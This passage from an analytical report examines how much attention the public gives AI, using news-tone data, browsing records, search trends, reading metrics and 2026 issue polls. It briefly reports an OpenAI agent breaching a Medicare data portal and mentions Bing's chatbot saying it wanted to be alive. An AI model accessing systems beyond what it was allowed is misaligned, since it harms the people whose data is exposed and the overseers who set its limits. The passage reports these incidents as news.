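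In September, fear and concern made up 38% of the emotional signals in CARMA's articles and excitement 32%, the first time that fear had led. The share of coverage presenting AI as a risk or harm rose from 28% in 2025 to 41%. Positive articles fell from 47% in the first half of the year to 32%, while balanced articles rose from 12% to 32%. The remainder, which includes negative articles, fell from 41% to 36%. Editors seem to have added doubts to favourable stories more than they replaced them with hostile ones. CARMA's figures describe the tone of a sample, so they don't show whether the total number of AI articles rose or fell.

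Three stories from the autumn differ greatly in importance and in what they gave journalists to report. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes the dispute over credit that followed. That month, the Australian government learned that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

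No count described here can rank the three by coverage. The worldwide share of AI articles is known only to June, CARMA's sample ends in September, and the cryptography announcement is too recent. The theories of news suggest that the three would not be covered in order of importance. The Medicare breach did little damage, but it had a victim, a culprit and an angry prime minister. The proof probably matters more as evidence of what AI can do, but few readers can picture it, and a quarrel between mathematicians was an easier story for reporters than fluid equations. The cryptography finding could affect almost everyone who uses the internet, but the companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public, so there is little to report after the first day.

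A fair comparison would count articles about each event in the same outlets during its first, second and fourth weeks. It would have to treat Australian media separately, since a breach of the national health insurer would lead the news there whether or not AI was involved. It should also count later articles that mention the event in passing, because the proof might get fewer headlines than the breach in its first week but still appear in articles about AI for years.

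## What people search for, read and watch about AI

Measuring what audiences choose requires records of their behaviour, not just counts of published articles. The most detailed record for AI comes from *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study of the web pages that 900 American adults visited in March 2025. That month, 52% of them opened at least one news-site page containing an AI-related term, but only 8% opened a news article that discussed AI in depth.

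The participants belonged to a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits from random postal addresses, and they agreed to install an app that records their browsing. They made about 2.5 million visits to 1.1 million different pages. The researchers' software downloaded the text of the pages and searched it for a long list of terms, such as "ChatGPT", "neural network", "algorithm" and "Nvidia". Passing mentions counted, including AI headlines in an article's sidebar.

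Two people labelled 509 pages by hand to separate passing mentions of AI from serious ones. A statistical model trained on their labels then classified pages using five features, such as the number of AI terms on the page and whether any appeared in its title. On 400 further pages, the model found 97% of those that people considered substantially about AI. However, 28% of the pages it flagged were false positives, which would make the 8% figure too high. The standard for "substantially about AI" was also loose, since it included a stock market report that discussed the use of Nvidia's chips in AI.

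Other errors would make the figure too low. The app missed whatever people read in mobile apps or on untracked devices, including many work computers, and the software couldn't read articles behind paywalls. The undercount may be large. Only 13% of participants visited a chatbot's website that month, although a Pew survey the previous August had found that a third of American adults had used a chatbot at some point.

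Still, 93% of people visited a page that mentioned AI, and half of them did so at least 60 times in the month. Many of the mentions were things people would see without any interest in AI, such as AI summaries of customer reviews on Amazon or a link to Meta's AI tool on Facebook. Pages with AI as a main focus, including chatbots, made up fewer than one visit in 2,000. This helps explain why 47% of Americans said in 2025 that they had heard a lot about AI, even though few were reading about it in depth.

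Whether 8% is low depends on how much news the participants read. If about 2% of articles are about AI, as the estimate based on Piper and Pearman's data suggests, someone who opened 30 articles at random that month would have a 45% chance of opening at least one about AI. Someone who opened four, or about one a week, would have about an 8% chance. The result would therefore suggest weak interest if the participants read news regularly, but not if they opened only one article a week. The study also covered only AI, so it can't show whether more people read in depth about climate change or immigration that month.

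### Searches for AI and for its products

Google Trends, Google's public tool for search data, covers far more people over many years, but it doesn't give the number of searches. As *Computational Analysis of Speech Clarity Predicts Audience Engagement in TED Talks* (2026) explains, it takes a subject's share of all Google searches at each date and compares it with the highest share in the chosen period:

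index = 100 × (share of searches at that date ÷ highest share in the period)

Suppose 100 in every million searches concern AI risk in January and 400 in June, the peak. January then scores 25 and June 100. If an accident the next year raises the share to 1,000 in every million, January's score falls to 10 and June's to 40, although the searches made in those months haven't changed. The index also stays flat if searches for AI double while all other searches double too. Because each subject's peak is set to 100, separate charts for "ChatGPT" and "AI risk" can look alike even if one attracts a thousand times as many searches.

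*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of how the American public responds to advances in AI, looked for shared patterns in searches for 20 AI-related terms. The main pattern accounted for 58.8% of the variation. Another, accounting for 13.1%, separated a later surge in searches about generative AI and governance from earlier kinds of search. Interest in different AI topics therefore doesn't always rise and fall together.

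The study also compared its index with the share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, and found a correlation of 0.57. But the comparison used only three dates, and three pairs of unrelated random numbers would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

Searches about the dangers of AI seem to have been growing in 2025. In *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a question on LessWrong, a user described steady growth in Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety". Searches jumped on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August, and returned to the earlier trend the next day. One reply suggested the cause was a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems that opened on 6 June, but said the end date didn't fit well. Public interest rarely starts and stops on a single day, so automated searches or a change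 in Google's data are at least as likely to explain the jump. The steady growth before and after it is better evidence of rising interest, although Google's index doesn't measure how many people were searching.

AI products appear prominently in Google's annual lists of fast-growing searches. In 2025, the chatbot Gemini came first worldwide and its Chinese rival DeepSeek sixth, according to Search Engine Land. Google's *Year in Search 2025* explains that the lists rank searches by how fast they grew compared with the year before, not by how common they are. A product searched for equally often in both years would not appear.

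People who search for an AI product usually want to use it rather than read about AI as an issue. Google reports that the top American searches beginning "best AI for" were about coding, writing and maths. Chapekis and colleagues found that one participant in ten searched for something directly related to AI, most often with some combination of the words "AI" and "ChatGPT".

### Wikipedia page views

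Wikipedia publishes actual view counts, but they can be just as misleading. Its article on ChatGPT was the most-read English-language article of 2023 (Fortune, 2023). It had over 52 million views that year, just under 19 million in 2024 and 43 million in 2025, according to *The most viewed articles of 2025*, an annual review by Wikipedia volunteers (Igordebraga, AndrewPeterT and colleagues, 2026).

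When views of Wikipedia's ChatGPT article fell in 2024, the volunteer who wrote the ChatGPT entry concluded that the chatbot had become too normal for people to read up on. After views rebounded, the same volunteer suggested that it had become even more normal, and that so many people now typed "ChatGPT" into their browsers that large numbers clicked on the article by mistake. There is some reason to doubt an explanation that fits both a fall and a rise, but the daily figures support the claim about mistaken clicks, since the article's busiest day of 2025 was 4 June, when ChatGPT had an outage. The rise also went against the general trend. According to Pew Research Center, human page views on Wikipedia were down by about 8% on the previous year.

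None of Wikipedia's ten most-read articles of 2026 is about AI. The list, reported in Ukrainian in bigmir)net's *Вікіпедія назвала найпопулярніші статті 2026 року* (2026), is mostly films, celebrities and the football World Cup, along with a war in Iran. An Indian film took tenth place with 17.6 million views. ChatGPT's absence may mean little, because the volunteers had already excluded it from their own rankings and the compilers of this list may have done the same. Ranking single articles also puts AI at a disadvantage, because people interested in AI divide their visits among dozens of companies, models and researchers, while people interested in a film mostly visit one article.

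### The most engaging news stories

Chartbeat, a company that measures how long visitors actively read pages on news sites, publishes a list of each year's most engaging stories. Only one of the 102 stories in *2025 Most Engaging Stories* involves AI. It is a BBC report, at number 43, about a woman whose close friend betrayed her with deepfake pornography, and it treats AI as the means of a crime. None of the top ten in *The Most Engaging Stories of 2024* was about AI. The 2023 edition of *Most Engaging Stories* includes, at number 69, a New York Times article in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote that it wanted to be alive.

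One of the 102 stories on the list is about AI, but this can't show that readers avoid AI articles, because such articles are also a small part of the news. If they make up 2% of all articles and do as well as the rest, the list should contain about two of them, and by chance it would have one or none about 40% of the time. The list does show that no story about AI as a public issue drew readers on the scale of the top story of 2025, which was about the deaths of the actor Gene Hackman and his wife.

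Chartbeat's staff also choose what goes on the list. They start with the 1,000 stories, out of 41 million, that people spent the most total time reading, and cut these to about a hundred, according to *The Most Engaging Stories of 2025*. They favour original reporting and leave out sports scores, most quizzes and live blogs, so a live blog about a major AI accident would not qualify however many people read it.

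The list covers only Chartbeat's clients and favours free sites, as Poynter (2024) points out, so a specialist AI article behind a paywall has little chance of reaching the top. The ranking uses total reading time, which gives large general news sites a big advantage. CNN alone had 39 of the 105 stories in 2023.

Even the most-read stories account for very little of what people read. People spent 182 million minutes reading the political stories on the 2025 list, about 0.1% of the 187 billion minutes Chartbeat recorded across its clients. Time spent reading about AI could have doubled through thousands of modestly popular articles without adding a story to the list.

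A single publication's ranking can look quite different. Intelligencer (2025), New York magazine's news site, had a story about ChatGPT ruining college among its 20 most-read of the year. Its editors wrote that readers had "gravitated" to stories that made sense of a reality shaped by AI and Donald Trump. However, the editors were promoting their own work, and one story in 20 is a small share. The story may also have had an advantage over articles about AI in general, because cheating at college directly affects many readers or their children.

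Important subjects can also be missing from most-read lists. The New Yorker's 25 most-read stories of 2023 included nothing on Trump, the war in Gaza or politics, though the magazine covers all three at length. Michael Luo, who edits its website, suggested to Poynter (2023) that its readers might be tired of heavy topics. If so, AI's dangers may be missing from a most-read list more because readers want lighter stories than because of what they think about AI.

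### Warnings from inside AI companies

In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced a podcast interview with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The introduction argued that people had begun using AI for work, school and children's parties, and that "collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world". This was the impression of people who follow the subject closely, and they gave no audience figures to support it.

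Six months later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared the post's reach with that of two earlier resignation posts.

| Who resigned | Company | Date | Views of the post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
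| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

Coxon's post shows that the public had not tired of warnings from AI researchers, or at least that a familiar warning could still reach a very large audience. Comparing only Leike and Sharma in February could have led someone to the opposite conclusion. The model by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues allows for renewed attention of this kind, because a topic can regain its appeal after a quieter period.

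But three posts can't establish a trend. Their writers had different followings, and the counts cover different lengths of time. Lichtenberg also wrote about Coxon because Coxon's post had spread so widely. If every warning has a small chance of spreading widely, one eventually will, even if average interest never changes.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. The first is that a public backlash against data centres had prepared people for bad news about AI companies. Several of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic also publicly backed his account, which made it harder to dismiss. The second is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it, whether or not it is true. Something as trivial as which accounts share a post first can start one. The next serious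 warning should also do well if the first explanation is right, but it might get a million views again if the second is.

Views are also a weak measure of attention. Lichtenberg treats the 100 million views as that many accounts, but one person can see a post several times, and a view doesn't mean that anyone read to the end. By comparison, Chartbeat reports that content about the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk drew 2.3 billion views on TikTok in seven days, and that content about the actor Diane Keaton drew 227 million on Instagram in the week after her death. Those totals combine many videos, and each platform counts views in its own way, so Coxon's post is still unusual for a single post. But the totals suggest that even the most widely seen AI warning competes with celebrity deaths for attention.

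### Videos, podcasts and books about transformative AI

Books and long videos take more time than posts, so their audiences are better evidence of sustained attention. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes hours to read. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems rapidly overtake human abilities, is also long, and video makers have turned it into films for people who wouldn't read the original.

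Raw view counts for videos about AI can mislead, because popular channels attract viewers whatever the subject. Suppose a channel that usually gets 10 million views gets 5 million for a video on *AI 2027*, while a smaller channel that usually gets 200,000 gets 600,000 for its version. The first video has far more viewers, but only the second did better than usual for its channel. A fair test would compare each AI video with the same creator's other videos of similar length and age. It would also include the creator's second and third AI videos, since the first may have succeeded because of its novelty.

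Podcast downloads can hold steady after subscribers stop listening, because many apps download new episodes automatically. Newsletter subscriptions likewise continue until someone cancels them. A writer who says that AI posts "always do badly" may be right about clicks but overlook subscribers who came for those posts. A writer who specialises in AI has no ordinary audience for comparison. Book sales count buyers rather than readers, and people who buy a book about extinction may already fear it, as most people at the Harvard talk did.

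### Total attention, attention per item and new audiences

Attention to the average AI article can fall because people are reading less news overall. Chartbeat's *The Most Engaging Stories of 2023* and the two later editions give the total reading time and number of items across the company's clients. Dividing the first by the second gives the overall average reading time per item.

| Year | Items published | Minutes of reading | Minutes per item |
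| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 39 million | 228 billion | about 5,800 |
| 2024 | 38 million | 204 billion | about 5,400 |
| 2025 | 41 million | 187 billion | about 4,600 |

Reading time per item fell by about 22% across all topics between 2023 and 2025, so a 22% fall for AI articles would not suggest that readers were tired of AI in particular. Only a steeper fall for AI articles than for other articles on the same site would point to saturation. The comparison needs to be within one site because part of the general fall may come from changes in Chartbeat's clients.

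Total attention to AI has probably grown. People search for and use AI products far more than they did before ChatGPT, and searches about AI risk trended upward in 2025. But people could be searching for AI products more without reading any more about what AI might do to society. These records also don't show that attention has grown as fast as AI's capabilities, because none of them tracks how much people read about AI over several years.

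If attention is growing, it can do so because more people take an interest or because the same people read more:

visits per adult = share of adults who visit × visits per visitor

Suppose 8% of adults read two in-depth AI articles a month. Page views would double if 16% of adults read two articles each, or if the original 8% read four each. In the first case, twice as many voters would know something about the subject, but in the second, campaigners would mostly be reaching people they had already reached.

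Chapekis and colleagues recorded only one month, so we can't use their study to distinguish these kinds of growth. It does show that passing exposure to AI was already broad, with no major differences by age, education or gender. Deliberate use varied more by age, with 20% of adults under 30 visiting a chatbot's website, compared with 13% of all participants. The 20% of participants who browsed the most made an average of about 300 visits each to pages that mentioned AI, but people who visit more pages would come across more mentions of any topic.

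Saturation may be the wrong explanation for the 92% who opened no in-depth news article about AI that month. Some may have had enough of the subject, but others may never have been interested in it or may have seen no article that seemed relevant to them. More articles of the same kind would do little to attract any of these groups, but a report on layoffs at a local employer might attract those who had never been interested.

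## How AI ranks in surveys of the most important issues

Surveys can measure worry about AI even among people who never read articles about it, who may still be worried. In the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans told pollsters that AI worried them. But in other polls that year, when people had to choose the most important issue, only about 1% or 2% chose AI. Both results can be right, because someone can worry about AI and still think another issue matters more.

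### How worried people say they are

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The following month, Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll by AP and the research organisation NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all five.

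Opinion of AI clearly leans negative, but the share of people who give a negative answer depends on the question's wording. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 53% said more harm. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans called AI's impact on society today negative and 10% called it positive, while a majority called it mixed. The two questions cover different things, but they also offered different answers. Ipsos let people say the impact was mixed, while people with mixed feelings in the Quinnipiac poll had to pick a side or give no opinion.

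Those who say they are concerned about human survival can also include people who are only slightly worried. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity can reasonably be "somewhat concerned." The whole poll was about AI, so respondents already had the subject in mind, and it followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked the same people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the same. So at least 40% of Americans were concerned about human survival but did not see autonomous agents as the greater danger.

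People can also agree with a pollster without giving anything up. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Respondents did not have to say what they would pay for those standards, or whether they would vote for a candidate who supported the standards but disagreed with them about taxes.

### AI's rank before and after the midterm elections

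EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that AP-NORC interviewed 1,119 adults in October 2026, before the November congressional elections, and that 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote. The economy got 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69% and the war with Iran 64%. Respondents could include AI without leaving out another issue. The five figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent counted more than three of the five issues as among the most important.

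Gallup also asked voters to rate issues that month. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. EconoTimes adds that 30% rated data centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for Iran. Concern about data centres is a poor measure of concern about AI as a whole, since a voter can fear AI without living near a data centre, or oppose a data centre because of its electricity use.

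AI ranks much lower when people have to choose between issues. The polling firm Echelon Insights gives voters a list of 16 issues and asks which is the biggest facing the country and which is the second biggest. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% put AI first and 2% put it second. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts what Congress's top priority should be, and 1% chose AI.

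After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. AI was "literally the bottom option" at 1%, said Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

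Open-ended questions give similar results. In July, Pew asked which one issue people most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% of registered voters gave an economic answer, and that AI was not among the answers given by at least 4%. Among all adults, 2% named technology or AI (Pew Research Center, 2026). When Gallup asked about the country's most important problem, also in July, less than 0.5% gave an answer in the category closest to AI.

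| Question, 2026 | How people could answer | Share for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could future AI threaten human survival? (September) | Say how concerned they were | 73% concerned |
| Which issues are among the most important for your vote? (October) | Name several issues | 35% |
| What are the two biggest issues facing the country? (July) | Choose two from a list of 16 | 4% |
| What should be Congress's top priority? (May) | Choose one from a list | 1% |
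| What one issue should candidates talk about? (July) | Name one in their own words | 2%, including other technology |
| What is the country's most important problem? (July) | Answer in their own words | Under 0.5%, including other technology |

### Why the results differ so much

In a hypothetical group of ten voters, everyone rates the importance of prices at 9 out of 10 and AI at 6. If a pollster asks whether AI concerns them, all ten say yes. If another asks for the biggest issue, all ten say prices. If a year of alarming news then raises AI's score to 8, all ten still say prices. They switch to AI only when its score passes 9.

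Real voters differ, so the change would be more gradual. But the share who name AI could stay near zero for years while AI came to matter much more to voters, and then rise quickly. So a flat line in this kind of poll is weak evidence that people's views have not changed.

Other issues show the same gap. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62% of registered voters called education very important to their vote. Yet when Pew asked adults in July for the one issue they wanted candidates to discuss, 1% said education. In May, 2% of the voters polled by Navigator Research made the conflict with Iran their top priority for Congress, but in October 64% of adults counted the war among their most important issues. A real change between May and October may explain some of that difference, but probably not most of it.

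That only 1% or 2% of people name AI therefore doesn't mean the rest are indifferent to it. The 35% in AP-NORC's October poll is stronger evidence of low concern, because people could name AI without leaving out any other issue, and nearly two-thirds still did not.

Offering people a list of issues also changes their answers. Pew gave half of its July respondents no list and the other half a list of five issues, with space to write in another.

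| Issue candidates should discuss | In their own words | With a list of five issues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | 27% | 47% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Government ethics or Trump (not on the list) | 11% | 3% |
| No answer | 27% | 2% |

Healthcare was on the list in the second version and got almost five times as many answers as in the first. Government ethics and Donald Trump were not on the list and lost most of their answers. AI was not on it either, and a poll that leaves AI off its list will find almost no interest in AI, whatever people think.

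Being on a list doesn't seem to help AI as much as it helps healthcare. A fivefold rise from Pew's 2% would give AI about 10%, but only 1% or 2% of voters who saw AI on a list of issues chose it first. Those lists were longer than Pew's, so the answers would have been spread across more issues. Still, many people seem to recognise healthcare as the answer they had been looking for, and few react that way to AI.

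Pollsters may also record some concern about AI under other headings, such as jobs. Pew can't have missed much concern about AI under jobs, because only 1% of answers were recorded there. If all of those people had meant AI, its share would have been about 3%. Pew could have missed more among the 6% who mentioned the economy in general, the 9% whose answers were recorded as "other" and the 27% who gave no answer.

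Vaguer worries are even harder to code. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said in the discussion reported by Mills that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing AI had done. Someone with that complaint might tell a pollster that the main problem is corruption, the economy or Trump.

Questions that allow only one answer also miss people's second choices. Echelon Insights' second question partly addresses this, and it doubles AI's share in July, but only to 4%. In December 2025, AP-NORC went further and let 1,146 adults list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on. AI was not among the ten most common specific answers, which ranged from immigration at 44% to taxes at 13%, according to AP-NORC's *2026: The Public's Priorities and Expectations* (2025). So, at least before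 the events of 2026, most people did not rank AI just below their top issue.

### Trends since 2023

Pew Research Center has the longest comparable record of public concern about AI. It asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Over those three years, AI systems went from writing passable essays to doing work that would take a programmer a day.

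On this measure, concern jumped once and then levelled off. But the question records which feeling is stronger, not how strong it is. Someone who was slightly more worried than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. So would someone who has grown both more worried and more excited but still feels the two equally. The flat line shows that few people have changed their answers, but people could still have become more worried.

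Other series show some movement. In a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten Americans said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Attitudes had improved in the two years before that rise, so it may partly have reversed an earlier fall. Answers to the Quinnipiac University Poll's own question about harm and good changed little between March and September 2026. Together, the three series suggest that concern rose sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared and has fluctuated since, with no sign that it has risen in proportion to what AI can do.

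Polls have tracked the salience of AI for a much shorter time. Echelon Insights asked the same question several times in 2026. The share who put AI first or second was 3% in Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), then 4% in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and in July. In a poll of 1,000 people, one percentage point is ten people, so we can't tell from these figures whether salience grew slowly or not at all. All three polls came before the disclosures and warnings of late July and September.

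There are indirect signs of growth over a longer period. When Pew asked voters a similar question by telephone in June 2018, its published list included answers given by as few as 1% of voters but had no category for technology or AI. By 2026 the list had one. Navigator Research reported no figure for AI in its four earlier surveys, from February 2025 to February 2026, then added the subject in May 2026.

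Rapid growth can also be hard to see when percentages are very low. Suppose the share of people who name AI rises from 0.5% to 2% while AI becomes ten times as important. The share has quadrupled, which is an elasticity of about 0.6, far from saturation. But in a chart that also shows the economy at 27%, both figures would look close to zero.

Comparing polls that use different methods could suggest a false trend or hide a real one. Methods can change even within a single series. In early October 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked registered voters an open question about the most important issue and sorted their answers into categories. Its poll of 9–11 November covered US citizens, not just registered voters, and its table on the most important issue isn't labelled as coming from an open question. A difference between the two polls could come from the election, the wording or the people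 asked.

### Comparison with climate change

Climate change is a useful comparison because it is also a long-term danger that many people take seriously but few rank first. In autumn 2025, 35% of registered voters said global warming was "very important" to their vote, according to *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*, an EnviroNews Nigeria report on research by George Mason and Yale universities. The figure for AI in AP-NORC's October poll was also 35%, but the two polls asked different questions of different groups.

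AI and the environment are also close when people have to choose. In Pew's open-ended question, technology and AI got 2% and the environment got 1%. In Echelon Insights' July poll, AI and the environment each got 2% of first choices, but the environment got 4% of second choices and AI got 2%.

Gallup's ratings allow a rougher comparison. In October 2022, 26% of voters rated climate change extremely important to their vote, the lowest share for any issue tested, according to The Center Square. In 2026, 30% said the same about building data centres. Voters may have rated most issues higher in 2026, so the four-point difference is weak evidence that data centres mattered more to them than climate change did in 2022.

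AI has reached roughly the same rank as climate change less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, while climate change has had decades of news coverage and four waves of media attention. AI may have risen unusually fast, or voters may just put most distant dangers near the bottom, although nuclear war ranked high in the mid-1980s. The ratings favour the first explanation, since 35% is well above the minimum. The single-choice polls can't show which is right, because almost any issue outside the economy, immigration and corruption gets a few per cent.

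National averages can also hide change, as polling on climate shows. The share of people who call global warming very important, 35%, is only three points higher than in 2014. Over that time it rose 12 points among liberal Democrats, to 65%, and fell four points among conservative Republicans, to 4%. Concern about AI doesn't yet divide people this way, as majorities of both parties told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. If it came to, AI could become a leading issue for one group of voters without rising much in national polls.

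### Other countries

The United States is among the more worried countries. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea. British opinion seems closer to American opinion. GovAI reviewed existing polls and concluded that both publics may be more concerned than optimistic, but it called the evidence mixed and warned against applying it elsewhere. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

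These surveys compare how people in different countries feel about AI, which is a poor guide to how high they rank it as an issue. A South Korean who is excited about AI might want politicians to talk about it constantly because they see it as an industry the country must succeed in, while an Italian who is worried about AI might still rank wages first. To compare how high AI ranks across countries, pollsters would have to ask the same open-ended question in each country at about the same time, then separate people who named AI as a danger from those who named it as an opportunity.

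### What congressional staff expect

Politicians respond to what they think voters care about, which may differ from what polls find. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the 2026 midterms. Inflation and the cost of living came first, named by 93%, followed by the economy at 74%. Only 6% named AI or data centres, including 7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff.

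The 6% is the share of staff who placed AI among voters' top three issues, not their estimate of how many voters care about it. AI was nowhere near the top three in the polls, so the other 94% were right. But they could wrongly conclude that voters have no view on AI. Cygnal's respondents ranked AI last among their reasons for voting and still wanted a crackdown on AI companies. A member of Congress may lose few votes by ignoring AI but could lose more by openly siding with the industry, because an opponent can then raise the subject with voters who would not have brought it up themselves.

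## Survey evidence that people are tired of hearing about AI

A few surveys have asked more directly whether people want to hear less about AI, which a low rank in issue polls doesn't show. The best-known result comes from Talker Research, which surveyed 2,000 adults online between 5 and 8 March 2026 and found that 54% of Americans were "getting tired of hearing" about AI. Newspapers reported the result in April. In the same survey, 46% said AI was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape, and another 29% said it was mostly pushed on them by social media or work.

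### How much weight the 54% can bear

Talker Research commissioned and ran the survey itself, so no AI company or campaign group paid for it. But the firm benefits from striking results, because it makes its money from surveys that promote its clients in the media. It also lets publishers reprint its stories for free, and Scripps News' *More than half of Americans are 'getting tired of hearing' about AI* repeats Talker's text almost word for word. The 54% figure has appeared in several outlets, but it comes from a single survey.

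According to Talker Research's *Process + methodology*, its respondents either belong to panels that reward people for answering surveys or accept a virtual reward while doing something else online. Talker sets quotas to get the mix of people it wants, but doesn't weight the answers afterwards. These volunteers may differ from other people in ways that quotas don't cover, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply. In a random sample of 2,000, the margin on 54% would be about 2.2 percentage points, small enough to be fairly sure that most Americans were getting tired. Talker belongs to a transparency scheme run by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), whose members promise to disclose their methods. According to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, the association doesn't judge how good those methods are.

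These volunteers may have been unusual. They were more likely to see AI positively (40%) than negatively (30%), while all five surveys that Our World in Data compared found the reverse. Different question wording might explain the difference. But if Talker's respondents liked AI more than the public does, the share of Americans who are tired of hearing about it could be higher than 54%.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. "Getting tired" covers both mild boredom and exasperation, and respondents could have had almost any AI topic in mind. Idaho Business Review's *Majority of Americans tired of hearing about AI despite widespread use* (2026) took the result to mean that people were weary of hearing about AI's "necessity and benefits", but someone sick of warnings about extinction would have given the same answer.

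### What young Hungarians and Americans want to discuss

The Hungarian Youth Research Institute asked a clearer question in 2025: "In your opinion, which topics should be discussed more in the public sphere?" It put eight topics to 1,000 people aged 15 to 39 in Hungary and 1,000 in the United States. AI ranked no higher than fourth in either country. Among Americans, 37% chose it, fewer than chose mental health, climate change (50%) or the future (46%). Among Hungarians, 21% chose it, fewer than chose the future (70%), mental health or family (52%).

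Hungarian Conservative treats these figures as a sign of fatigue, but people may not ask for more of a subject they already hear a lot about, even if they aren't tired of it. In the same survey, 76% of the Americans and 88% of the Hungarians said people talked about AI much more than five years before, the highest figure for any topic. Since 37% of the Americans wanted more discussion of AI, and 76% and 37% add up to 113%, at least 13% thought that discussion had grown a lot and wanted it to grow further.

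Among the Hungarians, 52% said people talked about mental health much more than before, yet it was still their second choice for more discussion. A subject can evidently get much more discussion without losing its appeal, so AI's low rank is some evidence of low demand, at least among young Hungarians.

The closest evidence of a trend is an earlier survey by the same institute, reported in *Can Trust Be Automated?* (Székely, 2025). The institute interviewed 1,000 Hungarians aged 15 to 29 online in December 2023 and January 2024. Respondents placed themselves on a four-step scale from "AI is talked about too much" to "AI isn't talked about enough".

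| Position on the scale | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Talked about too much | 29% |
| Closer to "too much" | 31% |
| Closer to "not enough" | 28% |
| Not talked about enough | 12% |

Daily News Hungary's *Number of young Hungarians using ChatGPT surprisingly high* reported that 60% believed there was too much talk about AI. But the scale had no midpoint, so people content with the amount of discussion had to pick a side. Only 29% chose the "too much" end of the scale.

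The two Hungarian surveys can't show whether fatigue grew, because they asked different questions and the second also included people in their thirties. In the earlier survey, 40% were on the "not enough" side of the scale, and in 2025 21% wanted more discussion, which looks like a sharp fall. If we count only the 12% at the far end of that side, it looks like a rise. Talker's result comes from a single point in time, so it can't establish a trend either.

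The earlier survey shows that people can complain about how much AI is talked about without turning away from the technology. Of these young Hungarians, 60% leaned towards "too much", half had tried ChatGPT or a similar tool, and one in ten used such tools regularly. In the institute's most recent survey, 34% of the same age group used one at least weekly.

### What people may be tired of

People who say they are "tired of AI" may mean advertisements and product features, AI-generated text and pictures, pressure from employers to use AI, or news and argument about its consequences. Only the last is fatigue with AI as a public issue. An office worker may resent the AI button that keeps appearing in her email program and still want to read about whether AI will take her job.

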